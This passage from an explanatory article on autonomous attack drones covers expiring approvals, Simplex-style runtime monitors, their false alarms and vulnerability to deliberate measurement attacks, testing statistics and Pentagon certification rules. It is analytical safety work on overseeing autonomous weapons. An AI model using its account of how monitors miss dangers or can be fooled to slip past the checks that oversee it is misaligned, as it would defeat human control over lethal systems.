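Oktenli's third part is meant to prevent this, because an approval tied to particular evidence shouldn't survive a change in that evidence. Designers still have to decide which changes count. A camera may produce 30 images a second, so an approval that lapsed with every new image would be useless. Tying the approval to one track for a few seconds is more practical, and it should lapse if the tracker loses the truck.

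An expiry time also depends on a reliable clock. Many machines take the time from satellite navigation, which an enemy can spoof. The drone can instead send a fresh random number with each request and accept an approval only if it contains that number. It can then measure the delay with its own timer, without knowing the time of day. The number has to be part of an authenticated message, or an enemy could copy it into a forged approval.

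A drone should accept an abort order however old it is, unless the operator has since sent a newer approval. Attack orders need a stricter rule because acting on a late one can kill the wrong people, whereas acting on a late abort usually means only a missed target. Numbering the orders lets the software determine which was sent last.

### A simple monitor for complex software

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a mechanism separate from the AI system should enforce rules about permission, because an enemy who can manipulate the system's inputs may also be able to manipulate its restraint. Before a high-stakes action, the mechanism would hold the weapon for a limited time and abort the action if no valid permission arrived.

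This resembles runtime assurance, which engineers developed to keep machines within safe limits when they can't fully verify the main software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known version, Simplex. A complex controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for danger and, if necessary, switches control to a simple backup controller. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

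The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works similarly. If it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and flying into the ground has been the leading cause of F-16 deaths, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that predicts what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the backup then took over. If any likely result would break a safety limit, the backup has to take over now.

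For example, suppose a drone on a practice dive at 60 degrees and 30 metres a second must stay above 10 metres. As in the earlier wave-off example, it loses 22.5 metres of height while pulling up. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the drone drops 2.6 metres between checks.

| Height at the check | Lowest point if the monitor waits one more interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36.0 m | 10.9 m | Leave the complex software in control |
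| 33.4 m | 8.3 m | Switch to the backup now |

The drone starts to pull up at 33.4 metres and levels out at 10.9, just above the limit. But if its altimeter reads 5 metres too high, the monitor will switch two checks later. The monitor will calculate a lowest point of 10.7 metres, but the drone will actually descend to 5.7.

An abrupt switch can be disruptive, so Singletary and colleagues blend the two sets of commands. Their system simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and calculates

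*M* = min(*m*₁, *m*₂),

where *m*₁ is the smallest margin from any limit during the manoeuvre and *m*₂ is the margin by which the aircraft ends in a condition the backup can hold, such as level flight. If *M* is at least zero, the backup can still save the aircraft. As *M* approaches zero, the system gradually gives more weight to the backup's commands and less to the pilot's.

The system was tested on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, acceleration and location, and the system prevented it every time. That is impressive for a full-sized jet, though in these flights the system supervised a person, not an AI pilot. Blending also suits steering much better than firing, because a missile launch can't be partial the way a turn can.

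According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup controller in the traditional Simplex design kept control permanently once it had taken over from the complex controller. This prevents repeated switching between the two, but it can end a mission because of one brief fault. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, so that the machine settles before the complex controller returns. Without this wait, switching between the controllers can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

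### Dangers the monitor can't detect

A backup is useful only if the monitor detects the danger, which requires a precise definition of that danger. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance as a "wrapper" around autonomous software, but calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a switching rule can be no better than the estimate of which situations the backup can recover from. If that estimate is too cautious, the backup takes over unnecessarily.

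A height limit is much easier to define than "the wrong truck". A monitor that could reliably recognise the wrong truck would have to be about as sophisticated as the tracker it was checking, which would make it too complex to verify easily. A simple monitor can instead enforce substitutes, such as a permitted area, a time limit or a maximum gap in tracking.

A monitor that checks only the vehicle's own safety can miss faults in how the vehicle carries out its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a simulated driving system with such faults. A monitor that predicted only dangers to the vehicle detected none of them, and the system violated restricted zones as often as it did with no monitor. A drone could likewise dive into the wrong truck while remaining under control and within its speed and height limits.

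Monitors can also raise far more false alarms than their designers expect. *RESCUE* (2026) tested several on robots controlled by AI models. One monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5% had a rate of 26.5% in use. Another scored 0.979 at telling failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But every failed run had lasted until the time limit, so the monitor could score well just by responding to run length. After a correction for run length, its score fell to 0.637.

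An enemy makes these errors more dangerous. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on mobile phone networks, argues that existing safety guarantees assume a monitor's measurement errors are either absent or random, not deliberate. A monitor that randomly misses one danger in 1,000 may be acceptable, but an enemy who finds out how to cause the miss can repeat it on every flight.

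Even a correct alarm can come too late. In the drone swarm that Giacomossi and colleagues propose, the monitor has 100 milliseconds to detect a motor fault and respond. They derive this from how quickly an unbalanced drone tips to 30 degrees, beyond which it may be uncontrollable. If *F* is the imbalance in thrust, *l* the length of the motor arm and *I* the drone's resistance to rotation, the time available is

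*t* = √(2 × angle × *I* / (*F* × *l*)),

with the angle in radians. They give a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and say it supports their target. But their own example values (60 newtons, 0.5 metres and 0.25 kilogram square metres) give 93 milliseconds, so in that case a response after 100 would be slightly too late. A milder fault would leave more time, but the design has little margin against the worst one.

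### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers describe a drone's situation with five yes-or-no conditions:

- Is the link working?
- Does the drone have a valid position?
- Can it see the target?
- Does it have enough energy to return?
- Is it inside its permitted area?

Five such conditions have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If testers examine each one during launch, transit, search and attack, they have 128 cases.

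One successful flight in each case would show very little about reliability. As with the land mine mechanisms, testers need about 300 trials of each case without a failure to say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A drone that failed 1% of the time would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. Even after such a test, an army that used the drone 10,000 times in those conditions could still see up to about 100 failures.

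Doing this for all 128 cases takes 38,400 trials, or more than five years of testing at 20 flights a day. By the same calculation, even if the 14 F-16 scenarios completed without a failure had all been repeats of one test, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19%.

Spreading 300 flights at random across the cases requires much less testing, but it measures the average failure rate rather than the rate in each case. A fallback that always fails in one of the 128 cases and works in the rest has an average failure rate of only 0.8%, and 300 random flights have about a 10% chance of missing the bad case entirely. Testers should at least try every case once or twice before running more flights in any of them.

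Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases by making each one cover many interactions. Eight well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair, such as "no link" with "attack" or "no link" with "no position". However, those eight include only half of the ways to combine a phase with two conditions. They might never test a drone that loses both its link and its position during an attack, which a jammer near a target may cause.

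The order of events can also matter, as it does in ArduPilot. Five conditions can fail in 326 sequences, counting those in which only some fail. That raises the total from 128 cases to 1,304, even if all the failures in a sequence happen in the same phase. A slow recovery rule adds more cases, because the weapon's permissions then depend on how long each signal has been back.

Real conditions are far more numerous. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, other vehicles and enemy actions can easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. It recommends failure path testing, which means deliberately causing problems such as invalid inputs or a broken network and checking that the system recovers or degrades in a controlled way. But testers can only cause the problems they think of. The drone boat that capsized a towboat was tied to it at the time, and few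 people would have thought to test that condition.

Simulation makes it practical to run 38,400 trials, but the results are informative only if the simulation is accurate. If a simulator produces independent losses, as the network emulator described earlier did, but losses on the real link come in bursts, running more trials only makes testers more confident in a wrong result.

Testing the monitor also requires many trials. Giacomossi and colleagues require their monitor to miss fewer than 9 failures in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to introduce about 3,300 faults and see the monitor catch every one. The faults would also have to resemble those that occur in service, which is hard to ensure if an enemy is choosing them.

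### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

American rules require testers to examine degraded states, but leave them to decide how much testing is enough. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers two kinds of testing for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Operational tests examine how well a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Several of the manual's requirements bear on fallbacks:

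- Testers must combine the live system with simulation to explore failure states and learn safely how well the system works in degraded states.
- Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, and give priority to test cases for them.
- Evaluators must consider whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.
- Testers must support monitoring after the system enters service, including ways to disengage it or return it to a safer mode.

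This is a good basis for testing a lost link, but the manual doesn't specify what a weapon should do after losing one, or how often its fallback may fail. A programme could explore a degraded state thoroughly in simulation and still choose a poor response to it. Oktenli also notes that the Pentagon's rules don't explicitly make a weapon's permissions over time a standard measurement. Adding it would take fairly little work, since the software already has to track those permissions. Testers could then see whether a two-second gap in the jamming had restored the weapon's permission to attack.

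The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, because test methods for that are the most mature. It therefore covers many target recognition systems, but not a drone component that learned evasive manoeuvres by trial and error or a language model that interprets the drone's orders. Such components may be the hardest to predict when a signal disappears.

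### The case for certification before purchase

ARI argues that testing should influence the decision to buy a system. In an April 2026 paper, it calls on Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. They would also have to supply a model card, a document listing gaps in the training data, the conditions in which the system works, its known failure modes and the uses it is not certified for.

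Demanding a different design becomes much harder politically once an army depends on a weapon and a company depends on the contract. The choice of training data and the range of conditions tested also largely determine how much an operator can later do about a failure.

ARI gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyse images. It initially had suitable training data only from the Middle East, and it worked poorly when analysts tried to follow refugees in Ukraine with it. Its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A model card could have warned the analysts in advance. A written warning isn't enough for a weapon that has lost its operator. The software would also have to prevent an attack outside the certified conditions.

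The main difficulty is that the certified product keeps changing. If units update their drones every two weeks, as Ukrainian ones do, a certificate issued before purchase soon covers only outdated software. Repeating 38,400 trials in real flights after each update is impossible. Requiring full certification for each update could leave crews with an older version that the enemy has already learned to jam.

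Task-based certification, which the Department of Defense guidebook recommends, could help by approving a system for one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot qualifies for more difficult flying. A drone might first get approval to return home without a link, and only later to finish an attack. After an update, testers could concentrate on the tasks it affects, but they would still need to rerun a fixed set of fallback tests each time, because a change to the tracker can alter when the software classifies a target as lost.

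A certificate for the AI model alone would also leave out much of what determines a fallback. The same software can behave very differently depending on its settings, as with ArduPilot and PX4. The certificate therefore needs to cover the model, the radio, the sensors and the permitted settings, and the drone should block takeoff if any setting is untested.
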